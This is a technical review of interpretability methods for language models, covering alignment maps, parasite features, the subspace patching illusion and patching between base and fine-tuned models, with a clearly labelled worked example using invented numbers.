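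They then tested indirect object identification (IOI) in four Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the first or the second name is repeated. Only the two largest models learned the task, but the non-linear map reached a perfect score on all four when their weights were still random. It could also match the algorithm to the trained versions of the two smallest models, though less accurately.

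These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. The map can learn to compute the answer itself, as an overly powerful probe can, but it can then also produce a hidden state that makes the model output that answer.

The largest model started to learn the task around training step 3,000. A map with eight blocks scored almost perfectly at every step, including step 0. Maps with one or two blocks reached perfect scores only later in training. The linear map's score rose roughly with the model's accuracy and came close to perfect only at the end.

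The clearest evidence comes from networks that Sutter and colleagues trained to use a known algorithm. The task was to decide whether (P and Q) or (Q and R) is true, where P, Q and R each say whether two lists of numbers are equal. One algorithm computes the two "and" statements first, and the other uses the equivalent form Q and (P or R). The table shows the IIA at the second layer. An intervention that left the network's output unchanged would score 0.5.

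| Algorithm the network learned | Map | IIA for that algorithm | IIA for the other algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (P and Q) or (Q and R) | Linear | about 1 | about 0.75 |
| Q and (P or R) | Linear | about 1 | about 0.65 |
| Either | Reversible network | about 1 | about 1 |

Only the linear map distinguished the two algorithms. But a linear map may miss a variable that the network encodes non-linearly, while a non-linear map may find one that the network doesn't use. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose between them. They lean towards the linear map for IOI because its score followed the model's ability, but say they cannot justify this formally. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model, so it too may have learned part of the task.

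### Parasite features

Linear maps can also find mechanisms that a model doesn't use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao et al., 2026) shows how such a map can connect a *discriminative* direction, which separates inputs by some property, to an unrelated *steering* direction, which changes the output when the hidden state moves along it. Together they can look like a single feature that detects the property and controls the output.

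Suppose a language model follows English verb agreement, and its hidden state contains two numbers, (*g*, *n*). The first is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman". Only the second affects the verb. The model outputs "is" if *n* is below −0.5 and "are" if it is above 0.5. "Man" is at (−1, −1) and "woman" at (1, −1), so both get "is". It would therefore be false to claim that the model uses singular verbs for men and plural verbs for women, as in "The woman next to the counter are".

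Swapping one coordinate of an invertible linear map has the effect

new h = h_base + (r · (h_source − h_base)) w

Here r is the direction that the map reads and w is the direction in which it moves the hidden state. In a rotation, the two are the same. In a general linear map they can differ, as long as r · w = 1. Let r be (1, 0) and w be (1, 1). Patching from "woman" into "man" gives

(−1, −1) + 2 × (1, 1) = (1, 1)

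and the model outputs "are". Patching from "man" into "woman" gives (−1, −3), and the model outputs "is". If patching between two subjects of the same gender should change nothing, as in the paper's experiment, the false claim passes every test.

In general, the two groups must be far apart compared with the spread within each. Let w be (1, *k*), and let *g* vary by up to 0.1 around −1 and +1. Two subjects of the same gender then differ by at most 0.2, so 0.2*k* must stay below 0.5, the distance from *n* = −1 to the nearer threshold. Subjects of different genders differ by at least 1.8, so 1.8*k* must exceed 1.5, the distance to the other threshold. Any *k* between about 0.84 and 2.5 works.

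A rotation has less freedom because it cannot amplify the difference. At 45 degrees to both directions, it moves *n* by only half the difference in *g*. In the example, *n* would rise from −1 to 0, which is not enough. If the genders were at −3 and +3, *n* would rise to 2 and the rotation would work too.

### Results on agreement and addition

Sutter and colleagues tested a map that is only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotates the hidden state and then applies an invertible linear map to two of the coordinates, one of which they swap. In Pythia-1B, this map made the subject's gender control the number of the verb, and worked better than a rotation. In Qwen2-1.5B, it shifted the odds towards the target verb form by a factor of about 17 at its best layer, compared with 8 for a rotation. In GPT-2 medium, both maps shifted the odds by a factor of about 12, so even a plain rotation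 can find a mechanism the model does not use.

The second task was adding two-digit numbers with Llama-3.1-8B, which gets over 99% of these sums right. Here the proposed variable, whether to carry a one into the tens column, is plausible. For example, 27 + 64 involves a carry and 18 + 11 does not, so patching the variable from the second sum into the first should change the first answer from 91 to 81. Earlier work had failed to find this variable with rotations, but patching with the more flexible map produced the intended answers.

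Three further tests suggest that the map had found a mechanism the model does not use. First, Sutter and colleagues moved hidden states around the plane of the two coordinates and recorded how the answer changed. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but the answer changed by 10 only along the other. When they ran the same test on real subject-verb agreement, singular and plural prompts already lay in the regions where the model produces the matching verb form.

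Second, deleting the plane hardly affected addition. Accuracy was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for the intact model and an average of 99.12% after deleting random planes. This is only weak evidence of a parasite, for the same reason as with the single-direction deletions in the previous section.

Third, they trained the map to add or subtract a number between 1 and 9, instead of 10, whenever the carry changed. It succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for every number. This is the strongest of the three results because carrying has nothing to do with adding, for example, 3 to an answer. A high success rate for 10 is therefore no evidence that the model has a real carry variable. The model may still have one, and the paper notes that the model might encode it non-linearly.

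The definition of a parasite also leaves some cases unclear. It requires the two directions to be causally independent in the model, but the paper doesn't define independence exactly. It gives two conditions, either of which should be enough. The first is that the concepts are unrelated in the training data, and the second is that moving along one direction leaves the threshold on the other unchanged. Gender and verb number clearly meet the first condition. A carry and the tens digit do not, because arithmetic connects them, so the conclusion about addition depends on the geometry and the tests above.

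### The subspace patching illusion

Researchers found a related problem in 2023. In their simplest example, a network receives an input x of 1 or −1 and stores it as (x, x, 0). Its output is the first number plus twice the third. The second number has no effect on the output. The third is dormant, meaning it would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0.

Patching from the input −1 into the input 1 along a direction that mixes the second and third numbers equally changes the hidden state from (1, 1, 0) to (1, 0, −1) and the output from 1 to −1. We would expect the same output from patching x, but the first number, which the network uses, has not changed. The output changes because the ignored second number differs between the two inputs, and patching along the mixed direction turns that difference into a change in the dormant third number.

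The same thing happened in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. Distributed alignment search was used to look in the layer 8 MLP, which is not part of the known circuit, for a direction that encodes the position of the repeated name. Patching all of that MLP's neurons raised the logit difference by about 0.4, but patching only the direction found by the search lowered it by about 1.3, as if the MLP carried the position signal. A search in an MLP with random weights found a direction with an even larger effect.

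According to Sutter and colleagues, Wu and colleagues replied that an intervention may legitimately involve directions that later layers do not use. For example, a layer might write a variable equally to two numbers, of which later layers read only the first. Patching along the direction that contains both changes both numbers, exactly as a different input would have. An intervention that involves an unused direction is therefore not necessarily an illusion.

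This is a fair objection, and the question can be hard to settle. In suitably rotated coordinates, the suspicious direction in the toy network above looks like an ordinary variable that both reflects the input and affects the output. In GPT-2 small, the main reason to distrust the direction was independent evidence that the MLP does not take part in the task.

*Parasite Features* treats the 2023 illusion as a special case of a parasite. A parasite does not require an ignored or dormant direction. The model may use the discriminative direction for another purpose, such as choosing between "he" and "she", and the steering direction may be active on ordinary inputs. The problem with a parasite is that it connects two things that the model keeps separate.

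### Hidden states that no input produces

An interchange intervention combines parts of two hidden states, which may create a state the model never produces by itself. In the 2023 example, no input gives a third number other than 0. In the gender example, patching "man" into "woman" gives *n* = −3, although all real singular subjects have *n* = −1. The model's behavior in such states may reveal little about how it normally works.

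Grant and colleagues call these states divergent representations and, according to Sutter and colleagues, distinguish harmless from pernicious divergence. Divergence is harmless if the hidden state moves only in directions that do not affect later layers. It is pernicious if the intervention pushes the state outside its normal range and thereby triggers behaviour through a pathway that real inputs do not activate. This distinction fits the reply by Wu and colleagues, since an unusual state alone does not invalidate an experiment.

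Researchers can look for divergence by checking whether each patched state is farther from the nearest real state than real states typically are from each other. The limit on gradient edits in the previous section has a similar purpose. But the distance check doesn't catch every parasite. For example, patching "woman" into "man" gives (1, 1), which passes the check because "women" would normally be there, but is the wrong state for a sentence about a single woman.

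### Three replies

The simplest response is to restrict the map. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* recommends a linear map if there is reason to think the model encodes the variable linearly. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh the map's accuracy against its complexity. A restricted map is less able to learn the task itself, but parasites show that it can still find a mechanism that isn't real.

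Another response is to require that the map work on unseen inputs. In the main IOI experiment, the test sentences were new but used the same names as the training sentences. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the non-linear map failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model it still scored perfectly, and the linear map did reasonably well. (In the paper's discussion they say only that the map fails to generalise to new names, but the results in their appendix show that this applies to the untrained model.) Geiger and colleagues also argue that the question of which maps to allow is best studied together with generalisation and prediction.

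Both replies still require an assumption about how the model stores information, so the choice of map should be part of the claim. "Llama-3.1-8B has a carry variable" is too strong a conclusion from the addition experiment. It would be more accurate to say that a linear map of a certain kind, at layer 20, finds a coordinate that changes the answer as a carry would.

### Checks for an alignment map

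These replies suggest four checks, and the 2023 work adds a fifth.

| Check | Failure it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Train the map on an untrained network | The map learns the task itself | Parasites that use directions the network acquires in training |
| Try a deliberately wrong algorithm | The map fits algorithms that the network doesn't use | A problem with the proposed algorithm, if the wrong one is harder to fit |
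| Test on new names, words or numbers | The map memorises its training examples | Parasites, and wrong algorithms that give the right answers |
| Use maps of rising complexity | The result depends on a very flexible map | Parasites that a simple map can find |
| Swap the whole plane of the read and write directions | The map turns one property into a push along an unrelated direction | A map that learns the task or memorises examples |

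The first and third checks work best together. With familiar names, the non-linear map scored perfectly on both the trained and the untrained IOI model. On its own, this would suggest that the result on the trained model is worthless. With new names, the map succeeded only on the trained model. This is good evidence that the map relied on something the model had learned, but it doesn't show which algorithm the model uses.

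Testing on new inputs does little to reveal that a method has found a mechanism the model does not use. In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B judged the sentiment of sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding". Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained a map so that the topic, entertainment or food, controlled the judgement instead of the adjectives. On test sentences whose nouns and adjectives were all new, the map still shifted the odds towards the target judgement by a factor of 37. It generalised because the model does distinguish the two topics and has a direction for sentiment.

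Researchers can catch this kind of failure by testing a wrong algorithm that keeps the proposed variable but gives it an absurd effect, such as adding 3 to a sum when there is a carry. The wrong algorithm should be about as easy to fit as the proposed one. In the equality task, one alternative stored the first list of numbers and did everything else in a single later step. Even the non-linear map scored only about 50% on it. This low score doesn't show that the map was safely limited, because the same map found two other algorithms at every layer. The alternative was probably too complicated for the map to fit, since it also failed on its 1.28 million training examples but fitted them almost perfectly when there were only 1,000.

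A reasonable order for testing maps is single neurons, a rotation, the slightly more flexible linear map, and then reversible networks with one, two, four and eight blocks. Each map should also be tested with two controls, the untrained network and the wrong algorithm. If the trained network passes with a simple map and the controls fail, the result is fairly convincing. If the trained network and the controls all start to pass at the same complexity, the score reflects the map more than the network. A jump between two simple maps is harder to interpret. In the addition task, a rotation failed and a slightly more flexible map succeeded, which could have meant either that the network used a more complex code or that the map had found a mechanism the network does not use.

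The last check is to patch the ignored and dormant parts of a suspicious direction as two separate coordinates. In the gender example, swapping both *g* and *n* from "woman" into "man" gives (1, −1), and the model correctly outputs "is". The false effect disappears because the patch also copies the singular value of *n* from "woman". If the sentences differed in number, the patch would carry over the plural value and the effect would remain. In GPT-2 small, the effect of the suspicious direction also vanished when the researchers patched its two parts separately.

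Most of these checks require retraining the map, which took about 2 minutes per layer for agreement in Pythia-1B and 95 minutes per layer for addition in Llama-3.1-8B, on one GPU. Testing nine absurd versions of the carry at a single layer would therefore take about 14 hours. The plane swap needs no retraining, so it makes sense to do it first.

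## A full analysis of a behaviour learned in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning trains an already trained language model further to give it a new behaviour, such as following instructions. To find out where in the network this training put the behaviour, researchers can compare the fine-tuned model with its base model. The comparison uses most of the tests described so far, because the change may lie in one layer, in several layers that work together, or in a form that linear probes cannot detect.

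### Patching between a base model and its fine-tuned version

Here the researcher runs the base model and the fine-tuned model on the same prompt and copies an internal value from one run into the other, whereas ordinary patching uses one model and two prompts. The copy is possible because both models have the same layers and hidden states of the same width. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so most directions should keep their meaning. If the two models had started from different random weights, they could store the same information along different directions, and the result might not be meaningful.

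The similarity between the hidden states of a base model and its fine-tuned version varies by model and token position. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) measured it on a scale where 1 means that both models arrange a set of texts identically. Three model families scored between 0.97 and 0.999 at the tokens of the text, but between 0.44 and 0.99 at the token where the answer forms. Gemma 3 scored as low as 0.42 even at the text tokens, so researchers should check each pair of models before patching between them.

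Patching from the fine-tuned model into the base model resembles denoising, and the reverse resembles noising. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) did both for 12 behaviours in three models by exchanging the KV cache, the stored keys and values through which later tokens read earlier ones. Habits such as always answering in German mostly passed to the base model with the cache, and mostly disappeared from the fine-tuned model when it received the base model's cache. Skills such as extracting records in a set format depended mainly on the fine-tuned weights during generation. In the Qwen models, harmful advice needed both the fine-tuned cache and the fine-tuned weights when the patch left out the last prompt token. In Llama, either one was enough to produce step-by-step reasoning.

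Replacing a model's hidden states for all tokens at one layer with those of another model creates a hybrid with the lower layers of the second model and the upper layers of the first. The hybrid does not simply repeat the second model's run, because the layers above the replacement keep the first model's weights.

### Preference tuning, one layer at a time

In *Alignment is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) used single-layer patching to look for the effect of training on human preferences. Chaudhury replaced the hidden states of the 16-layer base model, Llama-3.2-1B, with those of its Instruct version, one layer at a time. Each of the 80 test cases paired a response that people preferred with one they rejected, and the output measure was the log probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one.

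Patching the middle layers raised the measure most, while patching in random noise or the base model's own states had almost no effect. Copying only the four largest components of variation at layer 9 worked as well as copying the full states (161.6 against 160.3). A sparse regression that predicted the gain from the distance between the two models' states kept only layer 8 as a predictor. Chaudhury concludes that preference tuning acts through a small subspace in the middle of the network.

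The regression supports this only weakly. Its coefficient for layer 8 is negative, so a larger difference between the models at that layer went with a smaller gain. The peak in the middle may also come from changes in lower layers, because the patched states include those layers' output. The paper describes the Instruct model as the product of supervised fine-tuning in one place and of direct preference optimisation in another, so it is hard to attribute the result to preference tuning in particular.

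Patching in the reverse direction, from the base model into the Instruct model, changed little. Chaudhury takes this as evidence that the information flows one way, but redundancy would produce the same pattern. If either the tuned lower layers or the tuned upper layers are enough to produce the behaviour, patching tuned lower layers into the base model will help it, while patching base lower layers into the tuned model will not hurt it, because its upper layers are still tuned. The behaviour would then not be confined to the middle layers.

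Chaudhury says the study's main limits are that it covers only one model family and part of one dataset, and that it uses only linear interventions on single layers. Chaudhury suggests non-linear and cross-layer interventions as future work.

### First-divergence cross-patching

*Same Targets, Different Computation* (Zhou, 2026) tests whether the changes fine-tuning made to late layers depend on the changes it made to earlier layers.

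1. Give both models the same prompt and compare their most likely next tokens. As long as they agree, add the token to the prompt and continue.
2. Stop at the first disagreement. The output measure Y is the logit of the fine-tuned model's choice minus the logit of the base model's choice.
3. Run each model up to a fixed boundary, about 60% of the way through the layers, and save the hidden states of all tokens.
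4. Run each set of saved states through each model's late layers. This gives four values of Y.

All four runs use the fine-tuned model's final rescaling and unembedding, so only the layers differ. The effect of switching to the fine-tuned late layers is then

effect on base states = Y(base states, tuned late layers) − Y(base states, base late layers)

effect on tuned states = Y(tuned states, tuned late layers) − Y(tuned states, base late layers)

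interaction = effect on tuned states − effect on base states

If we treat the late layers as a single component and the fine-tuned model as the clean run, these are the PIE, the NIE and INT.

Zhou tested five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on 600 prompts. On average, the tuned late layers raised Y by 0.759 logits on base states and by 2.439 on tuned states. The difference between these effects, the interaction, was 1.680 logits (95% confidence interval 1.603 to 1.757). It ranged from 1.25 in Llama-3.1-8B to 2.53 in Mistral-7B. More than two thirds of the late layers' effect in the tuned model therefore depends on changes in earlier layers. The tuned late layers made the tuned model's choice the most likely token in 22.3% of cases on base states and 51.3% on tuned states.

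Not all fine-tuning has this effect. Zhou compared seven fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B on 1,400 prompts. The interaction ranged from −0.54 for OpenMath2, a mathematics model, to 2.20 for the final version of Tulu, a general assistant. On mathematics prompts, OpenMath2's late layers raised Y by 3.43 when given the base model's states and by 3.28 when given OpenMath2's own. Evidently, a large change in the late layers can have its effect without the changes to the earlier layers.

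Comparing the released models can't explain this because they differ in too many ways, so Zhou also ran a controlled experiment. He fine-tuned two versions of each base model to give identical responses in four formats, such as JSON or reversed text. One version learned to respond to ordinary instructions and the other to made-up codes such as "DAX". Using codes raised the interaction by 5.56 logits in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama-3.1-8B, and the interaction increased in all six comparisons between training runs. In Llama, though, the interaction was negative in all three runs with ordinary instructions and in two of the three with codes, so the codes mostly made a negative interaction weaker.

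The size of the shift also depends on the token used for comparison. Zhou changed this token during the analysis because the original rule gave both versions the same token in only 2 of 468 cases. Measured by the target token's logit alone, the shifts were 2.15 and 4.13.

The interaction in the five released pairs is more robust. It was positive at every boundary from 40% of the depth to the last layer, although it shrank from 1.67 to 0.34. Rotating one model's states to match the other's as closely as possible barely changed it (1.615 instead of 1.609). At randomly chosen later disagreements, it was only 56% as large as at the first disagreement, so the main figures do not apply to a typical token.

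Zhou acknowledges that the method measures the choice of one token rather than a whole response, and that the hybrids are not states a deployed model passes through. The comparison of released models is observational, and the controlled experiment covers only two base models and one simple task. Cross-patching also treats everything on one side of the boundary as a unit, so finding which layers interact requires a finer test.

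### Hybrids, and the difference between states and weights

A hybrid can behave unlike either of the models it came from. Laubrock asked models whether a person or an AI had written German texts, and measured sensitivity on a scale where 0 is chance and negative values mean that the model ranked the texts the wrong way round. Apertus 1.5 8B got worse at judging textbook summaries after supervised fine-tuning.

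| First 8 layers | Other 24 layers | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuned | Base | −0.50 |
| Base | Fine-tuned | 0.59 |
| Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | −0.04 |

The fine-tuned lower layers reduced sensitivity by 0.93 under base upper layers and by 0.63 under fine-tuned ones. The fine-tuned upper layers raised it by 0.16 over base lower layers and by 0.46 over fine-tuned ones. Training thus seems to have reduced sensitivity in the lower layers and partly restored it in the upper ones. But the intervals are wide, and small disturbances can reorder the texts when a model is close to chance. As a control, Laubrock built the same hybrids for a judgement about facts that fine-tuning had hardly changed, and they stayed close to the original models. That judgement was far from chance, however, so the control does not rule out the effect of small disturbances.

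In patching by token at layer 16, swapping the states of the text tokens between the two models had no effect, but swapping those of the question and the answer cue transferred the whole difference. Linear probes trained on one model also worked on the other with little loss at the text tokens, but less well at the answer token. Fine-tuning had mainly changed how the model uses information about the text, though in Apertus's lower layers the text states also carried part of the change.

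These patches show where a changed signal has its effect, which may not be where training changed the weights. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, note that a component may look important only because it collects signals from below. They therefore copy a component's *weights* into the base model and leave the prompt unchanged. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, swap in fine-tuned weights at particular tokens. They taught models new facts about which actors had appeared together. Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and the last token recovered nearly all of the new knowledge, while using them at all the other tokens recovered almost none. In some cases one of the two places was enough, and in others the model needed both.

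Intervening on one layer is sometimes enough to recover most of a fine-tuned model's performance. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), copying 16 directions at layer 18 from a fine-tuned model into its base model recovered about 91–94% of it.

### A worked example with invented numbers

All numbers in this example are invented. Suppose fine-tuning has taught a model to begin its reply with "Note" when the user writes in a different language from the one requested in the system prompt (the instructions that precede the user's message). The prompts cover all four combinations of English and German as the requested language and the user's language. The output measure is the logit of "Note" minus the logit of the base model's usual first token. When the languages differ, it averages −1.0 in the base model and +1.0 in the fine-tuned model, a gap of 2.0.

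The researcher runs the base model and replaces what one layer adds to the residual stream at the last token with what that layer adds in the fine-tuned model. (With whole hidden states, the patch at layer 18 would erase the one at layer 10.) Layer 10 restores 0.2 of the gap, layer 18 restores 0.3, and both together restore 1.4:

xINT = 1.4 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.9

This pair stood out among many, so the researcher repeats the test on held-out prompts and gets an interaction of 0.8. The researcher then checks for an interaction in probability. The probability of "Note" against the other token is 27% in the base model, 31% and 33% after the single patches, and 60% after both. The gains are 4, 6 and 33 percentage points, so the interaction is 23 points. If the logit effects had added up, the joint patch would have given 38% and an interaction of less than 1 point. The pair therefore interacts on both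 scales.

The random pairs of layers used for comparison should be about as far apart as layers 10 and 18, and the patches should change the residual stream by a similar amount. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that swapping blocks of early or late layers between a base model and its fine-tuned version lowered performance, so mixing two models can itself lower performance. *The Convergence Gap* (2026) controlled for this with random changes of matched size.

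Which layers the random sets contain also matters. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) studied how much a misleading hint, such as "I think the answer is B", sways a model before and after its last stage of training. Swapping attention patterns in six middle layers moved 61% to 73% of the difference between the two versions. In one model, some random sets of layers moved just as much, so the result failed a criterion set in advance. Those sets included a layer with an attention head that is important for this behaviour. New random sets without that layer all moved less than 30%. In the worked example, the researcher should therefore report random pairs that contain layer 10 or 18 separately from those that contain neither.

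The next step is to train linear and MLP probes on the last token's hidden states after layer 18. The labels are the user's language, the requested language, and whether the two differ. For the control task, each recurring topic gets a random label. The base model is a further control. If a probe predicts the mismatch equally well from the base model's hidden states, it has not found something that fine-tuning added.

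The researcher then erases what the probes found from layer 18 and every layer above it, runs a refit check, and compares the damage with the damage from deleting the same number of random directions.

The last step is to trace how the two layers produce the behaviour. A positive interaction could arise because later layers combine the outputs of layers 10 and 18, or because the base model's layer 18 cancels the patch at layer 10 unless layer 18 is patched too. To distinguish these explanations, the researcher patches layer 10 while holding layer 18 at its original base output. If later layers combine the two signals, the effect of layer 10 should stay near 0.2. If layer 18 was cancelling the patch, the effect should rise to about 1.1. Path patching can then identify the later component that uses both signals, and swapping the weights of layers 10 and 18 shows whether training changed those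 layers themselves.

### Three possible outcomes

The table shows three ways the invented example could turn out. Probe accuracies are for the fine-tuned model unless the row says otherwise.

| Test | Interaction with linear encoding | Non-linear encoding at layer 18 | Failed controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction on held-out prompts | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Random pairs with an interaction at least as large | 1 of 100 | 1 of 100 | 24 of 100 |
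| Linear probe, user's language | 98% | 75% | 97% |
| Linear probe, mismatch | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| MLP probe, mismatch | 96% | 95% | 94% |
| MLP probe, mismatch, base model | 55% | 54% | 93% |
| MLP probe, control labels | 56% | 55% | 57% |
| Logits lost after erasure | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Logits lost after random deletions | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

If the encoding is linear, linear probes can decode each language separately, and the MLP may only combine the two. Suppose erasing the language directions removes most of the behaviour, a newly trained probe then detects neither language, and cutting the connection from layer 10 to an MLP in layer 21 removes the interaction. The researcher can then conclude that, on these prompts, layers 10 and 18 supply two linearly encoded pieces of information that a later layer combines. This doesn't account for the whole behaviour, because 0.6 of the 2.0 logits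 is still unexplained.

For the non-linear case, suppose layers 10 and 18 write along the same direction. Each adds 0 if both languages are English, 1 if they differ and 2 if both are German, so the total is 0, 2 or 4. Later layers respond only to totals near 2. Patching only one layer brings the total to just 1, which is why the two layers interact. No threshold separates 2 from both 0 and 4, so a linear probe cannot detect the mismatch. It gets the user's language right 75% of the time, because it does no better than chance when the total is 2.

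The researcher can test whether the model uses this code by moving the hidden state along the direction and checking whether "Note" becomes likely at 2 and unlikely again at 4. If it does, the researcher can conclude that the model uses the mismatch at layer 18 in a form that a linear probe cannot read. Two layers write the code, but it is in the hidden state of a single layer.

In the last column, the interaction also appears on new prompts, but about a quarter of random pairs of layers interact just as strongly. The MLP probe detects the mismatch almost as well in the base model, and random deletions do nearly as much damage as the erasure. These results give no reason to single out layers 10 and 18 or to conclude that fine-tuning created the encoding. The difference of 2.0 logits is still real, and its cause may be spread over many layers.

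### What to report

A paper on such an analysis should state:

- which two models it compares and what training separates them
- what the researchers replaced (hidden states, a layer's contribution, attention patterns or weights), at which layers and tokens, and in which direction
- the output measure for both unaltered models and after every single and joint patch, with confidence intervals and on at least two scales
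- how many layers or pairs they tried, and which prompts they used for choosing and which for the final test
- the results for random layers and directions, the size of those changes, and any layers left out
- each probe's size and labels, and its accuracy on the real labels, on the control labels and in the base model
- the number of directions erased, a fresh probe's accuracy afterwards, and the effect of random deletions
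- the rules they set in advance, including any that the results failed, and later changes to the analysis
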